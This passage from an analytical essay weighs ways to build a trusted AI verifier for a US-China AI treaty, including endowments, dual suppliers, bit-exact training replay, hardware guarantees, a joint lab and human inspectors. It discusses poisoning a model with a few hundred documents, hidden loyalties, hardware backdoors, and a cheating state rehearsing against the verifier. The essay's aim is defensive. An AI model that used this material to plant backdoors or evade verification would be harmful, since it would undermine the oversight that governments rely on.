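| A neutral auditor | No help | Some help |
| A neutral host or key-holder | No help | No help |
| Human inspectors and no new AI system | Little to cut off | Little to rig |

### Paying in advance

The parties could give the builder its money up front, before it has accused anyone of wrongdoing, so that none of them could later stop an inspection by paying late. A verifier with 300 technical staff might cost $500 million a year to run. A fund of $5 billion would cover ten years, and one of about $17 billion could cover that cost indefinitely if the builder withdrew 3% a year.

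A government could still freeze the fund. In 2022 the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion that Russia's central bank held abroad. The builder would have to keep much of its money at home and spread the rest among several currencies. The donors would also lose their easiest way to discipline a corrupt builder, so the treaty might let them close the fund, but only if Washington and Beijing both agreed.

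A verifier could afford to stockpile chips. If 6% of its chips failed each year, a verifier with 4,000 H100s would need about 1,200 spares to last five years. At the $30,000 a chip that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses, all 5,200 would cost $156 million. The chips would stay useful for most of those five years. About 16 H100s can hold a model with a trillion parameters and leave some working memory, so 4,000 could run 250 copies at once, or 25 copies of a model ten times larger.

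The model would become outdated much sooner than the chips. The verifier needs a new base model every year or so, or every few months if it is to test the powers' accusations, and nobody can hand over next year's model in advance. The treaty could require both powers to deliver their latest models on fixed dates, but either could deliver late. An endowment would therefore give a verifier perhaps a year of full independence and a few more years of simpler work. It would give a frontier enforcer very little independence, because the largest data centres grow about tenfold in two years.

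### Two suppliers

A builder could also buy from both rivals. Suppose an American and a Chinese supplier each have a 20% chance of cutting it off during the treaty, and neither's decision affects the other's. (The numbers are only an illustration.) If the builder can manage with either supplier, its work stops only when both cut it off:

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

If it needs both, its work stops unless both keep supplying it:

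1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 36%

With one supplier, the risk would be 20%. Adding a rival supplier cuts it to 4% if the two can replace each other, and nearly doubles it if they can't. A builder that ran a Chinese model on American chips, and needed regular deliveries of both, would be worse off than one that got everything from the United States.

The 4% also depends on the suppliers deciding separately. If the second followed the first in half of cases, the risk would be 10%. CSIS suggests that buyers who dislike tracking features in American chips may turn to chipmakers in Europe or Israel, who could present themselves as neutral. But if TSMC made those chips too, one order from the US government could stop both supplies. American and Chinese suppliers are less likely to act together, though they might if the verifier had just embarrassed both governments.

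Replacing a supplier is easiest when the builder only has to run a finished model. Jacob Taylor and Joshua Tan, writing in the Taipei Times, list six organisations in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia that could run Apertus. If one dropped out, the others could take over its share. Training is harder to move between suppliers, because engineers have to adapt and test the software for each kind of chip. A new supplier may also make too few chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund put Huawei's output in 2025 at 200,000 AI chips a year. A verifier would need 2% of a year's output, but Leicht's frontier project would need 15 years' output even if Huawei's chips were as fast as Nvidia's.

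The builder should use both kinds of chip from the start, so that it never has to switch to unfamiliar equipment in a crisis. This would work only if the treaty obliged both governments to allow the sales. A second supplier would make a cut-off less damaging without threatening anyone, whereas Leicht's coercion shield tries to deter a cut-off.

Having two suppliers can also expose hidden control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests running the same calculation on devices from different suppliers. If one device has a backdoor that changes the result, the answers will differ, unless both suppliers planted the same backdoor. However, two AI chips without backdoors often give slightly different answers too, which makes tampering harder to identify.

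### Repeating the training exactly

The differences come from rounding. If a computer that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. AI chips add thousands of numbers at once, in an order that depends on their design. Over a long training run the small differences accumulate, so someone who repeats the run honestly will end up with different weights and cannot rule out tampering. This is true even of Apertus, whose developers published the data and code.

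In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn solved this problem for a small model. Their software fixes the order of every addition and of the training data, and makes different kinds of chip draw the same random numbers. They published the 1.6-billion-parameter model with all its data, its code and a fingerprint of the weights for each training step. An auditor can repeat a step on a home computer and should get exactly the same weights, so a difference of even one bit means that something in the record is wrong.

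At the speed of the original run, one H100 would need about 22 minutes to repeat a typical step and more than three and a half years to repeat the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many auditors to check a few steps each. Together, the auditors would have to check nearly every step, because the 250 documents that can plant a backdoor would fit into a single one. If they checked a random tenth of the steps, they would miss that step nine times out of ten. The American and Chinese governments could each avoid relying on volunteer auditors by repeating the entire run on their own computers.

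A perfect match proves that the weights came from the published data and code, but not that the data is fair. A builder could openly include thousands of documents that interpret the treaty as Washington would like, and the replay would still match. Because the data is published, though, Chinese experts could read those documents and object.

Training this way cost Gensyn about five times as much as ordinary training. The run took a month on 48 H100s, and the model still performs worse than a similar one trained on ten times as much text. If larger runs also cost five times as much, training a model like Apertus would cost about $60 million instead of $12 million, and a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP about $500 million instead of $100 million. A treaty's members could afford that, but they would also need Gensyn to open-source its proprietary arithmetic software, or somebody else to write a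 replacement that also runs on Huawei's chips.

A builder that starts from a downloaded model could use the method to verify the training it adds. *ReplayAudit* (2026) repeated 2,100 steps of further training on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched exactly. A Swiss builder could show Beijing exactly how it had trained a Chinese or American base model, but not how the base model's maker had trained it earlier. The tests used fixed examples, whereas much of today's post-training uses simulated tasks, and a replay would have to reproduce everything that happened in those simulations.

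### When openness helps the cheater

Anyone who can repeat the whole training run also ends up with the weights, so a state that wanted to cheat could practise on its own copy of the verifier. The builder could reduce the damage by choosing the records to examine at random and at the last moment, so that the state would not know in advance which ones would be checked.

Publishing an enforcer would be much more dangerous. A target could study its methods of attack and fix the weaknesses it exploits. Others could remove its restrictions and use it as a weapon, since it would already have the dangerous skills. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) reports that researchers have found ways to turn open-weight models towards harm in biology and cybersecurity on small budgets.

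The builder could instead let American and Chinese auditors repeat training steps in a guarded room and take out only the answer "match" or "no match". Both countries would then have to trust the computer that gave the answer.

### Chips that both sides trust

Nuclear inspectors have had this problem for decades. To confirm that a warhead is real without learning its design, they need a device that measures the warhead's radiation and shows only "pass" or "fail". The host worries that the device will leak secrets. Inspectors worry that the host has rigged it, because a host who controls everything "can design a machine that always gives you a green light", as the physicist Alexander Glaser told Princeton Engineering (2019).

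Kütt and Glaser (2019) report, in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, that almost thirty years of work had not produced a device for measuring radiation from nuclear weapons that both sides would accept. They built a prototype from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has about 4,200 transistors, few enough for experts to understand every one. The processor was designed in the 1970s, before anyone had planned such inspections, so its designers could hardly have planted a backdoor for them. The prototype can tell slightly different radiation sources apart in two or three minutes. But an H100 has 80 billion transistors, and no chip simple enough to inspect in this way could run a large model.

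*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a device to each AI chip that would check compliance and report only the result. The device would replace a trusted third party, so the parties might not need a neutral state such as Switzerland. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes one version that could block forbidden work and another that would only report it, leaving other states to retaliate. The reporting version would give its manufacturer less power over everyone else. Both versions would need a case that a determined government could not open unnoticed, and Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat such checks.

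Secure chips have a discouraging record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Intel's count of 55 weaknesses that became known in 2024 in its own and AMD's hardware security features. Inspectors could take randomly chosen chips apart and scan them layer by layer, but they might miss a well-made backdoor. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that researchers have built one by changing only the impurities that control how silicon conducts electricity. This backdoor adds no circuits and is almost invisible even under an electron microscope.

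Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), advises researchers to let each power use its own chips rather than look for one that both trust. Suppose the United States is checking a Chinese data centre. American devices inside it take fingerprints of the data going in and out, and China keeps the data. A glass splitter copies the light in the outgoing cable, so Chinese engineers can check that only fingerprints leave the building. Later the Americans choose some fingerprints at random. China puts the matching data into a sealed room, where an American computer and a Chinese one both repeat the original calculation. The result leaves the room only if the two computers' outputs match.

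Both sides have to trust the splitters and some other simple optical parts, which they can examine under a microscope. The inspectors need to catch a cheat only once. If 300 random checks find nothing, the inspectors can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the work breaks the rules.

The design is a working draft, and Cankaya does not settle what should happen when the two computers disagree. The cause might only be a faulty cable, but a guilty government could also use that as an excuse. A neutral engineer could referee such disputes. But if each power checks the other with its own computers, a neutral country doesn't have to supply the chips, and may not have to supply the AI system either.

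### A joint American-Chinese laboratory

The most ambitious alternative is for the rivals to build the system together. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that a race for military superiority in AI is dangerous even before anyone wins, because the losing country may attack while it still can. It also argues that neither country would agree to give up advanced AI, because both would lose its enormous civilian benefits. But a model costs almost nothing to copy, so the leader could end its advantage at once by sharing its best model.

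A promise to share would not be credible, because a country could hand over its second-best model and keep the best one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose combining a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one laboratory better than any other in the world, which they suggest calling "OpenSeek". Both governments would put their AI investment into it. It would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country, and the two countries would divide the computing power for running the models about equally.

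A joint American-Chinese laboratory building a treaty system would have the chips and the engineers, and neither government could cut off supplies without stopping its own project. Americans and Chinese would watch each other train the model, which would make a hidden loyalty harder to plant, though an engineer from either country could still try. If the system enforced the treaty, both countries would also have to approve a single version, since each would suspect one that the other had adapted.

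The plan does not fully solve the problem of secret models. An engineer could learn a method at OpenSeek and use it in a secret project at home. Goldstein and Salib say both countries are safe as long as the joint laboratory stays at the frontier, but neither could be sure of that without inspections. If recent Claude models really needed only 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a rival project might be fairly easy to hide.

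The country that is ahead would also give up more. The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. If the chips that run models are divided in the same way, an equal split would require it to hand over more than 40% of its own. That is hard to reconcile with the American aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (quoted in MacCarthy, 2026, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*). Secrecy is another obstacle. In 1963 President Kennedy proposed a joint American-Soviet trip to the Moon, and Khrushchev declined, partly for fear of exposing Soviet defence secrets, according to ZNetwork's *The AI Race and the Space Race*.

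Current diplomacy is far more modest. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want such talks limited to exchanging technical advice, excluding export controls and access to American models. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that the 2024 talks in Geneva made no meaningful progress and that diplomats, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation.

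### What rivals can safely share

A joint project could be much smaller than OpenSeek. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether sharing different kinds of research would make AI more powerful, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets or create a chance for sabotage. It rates verification methods and written safety standards as easier to share than infrastructure or tests of models. For example, a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may reveal what the testers know about such weapons, while a method for measuring how much computing a training run used reveals much less.

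Rivals have shared security technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, which it could do because the locks were simple to explain and made both countries safer. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival could plant a backdoor in a jointly built verifier, and suggest developing the verifier in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. That would work better for the measuring tools than for a large model, because outsiders cannot find a model's flaws by reading its weights.

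If the rivals built the system, a neutral country could audit the training by repeating randomly chosen steps on its own computers and publishing the results. For a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, repeating 1% of the steps would cost about $5 million at Gensyn's fivefold penalty. A sample that small could easily miss tampering in one step, but it would show whether the rivals generally kept honest records. Countries outside the treaty might trust the published results more than a joint statement from Washington and Beijing. Neutral engineers could also join the building teams, so that no change was made with only Americans or only Chinese present.

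The neutral host country would provide the building, the electricity and the guards. Cankaya wants guards and inspectors of different backgrounds who watch one another, which would be easier to arrange in Geneva than in Virginia. Hosting keeps either power from controlling the site alone, but the chips and the model would still come from the same suppliers.

The engineers could encrypt the weights and divide the key among the United States, China and Switzerland so that any two of them could unlock the weights. Each country would then help decide when the system could run. The simplest way to divide the key uses a straight line on a graph. The key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each country gets a different point on the line. Any number of lines can pass through one point, so a single country's point reveals nothing about the key, but two points determine the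 line and therefore the key.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that several parties approve any enforcement. If the treaty required all three shares of the key, a country that had broken the rules could block its own punishment. If two were enough, Switzerland would decide every dispute between the powers, and both would put pressure on it just when the decision mattered most. Splitting the key also wouldn't protect against a model that secretly serves one of the three governments, because they could follow the procedure correctly and still unlock it.

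### Human inspectors

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does not involve building a new frontier system. According to MIRI's *Summary*, it would move every cluster of more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth) into monitored buildings. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training run large enough to need monitoring. A technical body could pause a run it found alarming, and either country could ask for a short-notice inspection of a suspicious place. Both countries would have to agree to the main decisions.

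These inspectors would still need visas, laptops and somewhere to work, but no supplier could stop their work from abroad. A government could refuse to let them in, but the refusal would be obvious at once, and the treaty could count it as a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that interviews and whistleblower protection need little preparation, though how well they work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. The Oxford Martin School finds that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements.

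AI is harder to inspect than uranium. Enriched uranium stays enriched, so an inspector who arrives late can still measure it. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out that computations leave no physical traces, so a chip that trained a forbidden model last month looks like any other chip. Inspectors would have to be present during the training run or have records that the owner could not alter afterwards.

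They could probably manage this for a limit on large training runs, since the treaty would leave few such runs to watch. They could not manage it for rules about how people use finished models. Cankaya expects a checking system to screen millions of pieces of work a day, and only software could read that many. Governments that wanted such rules would still need an AI verifier and have to decide whose model it used.
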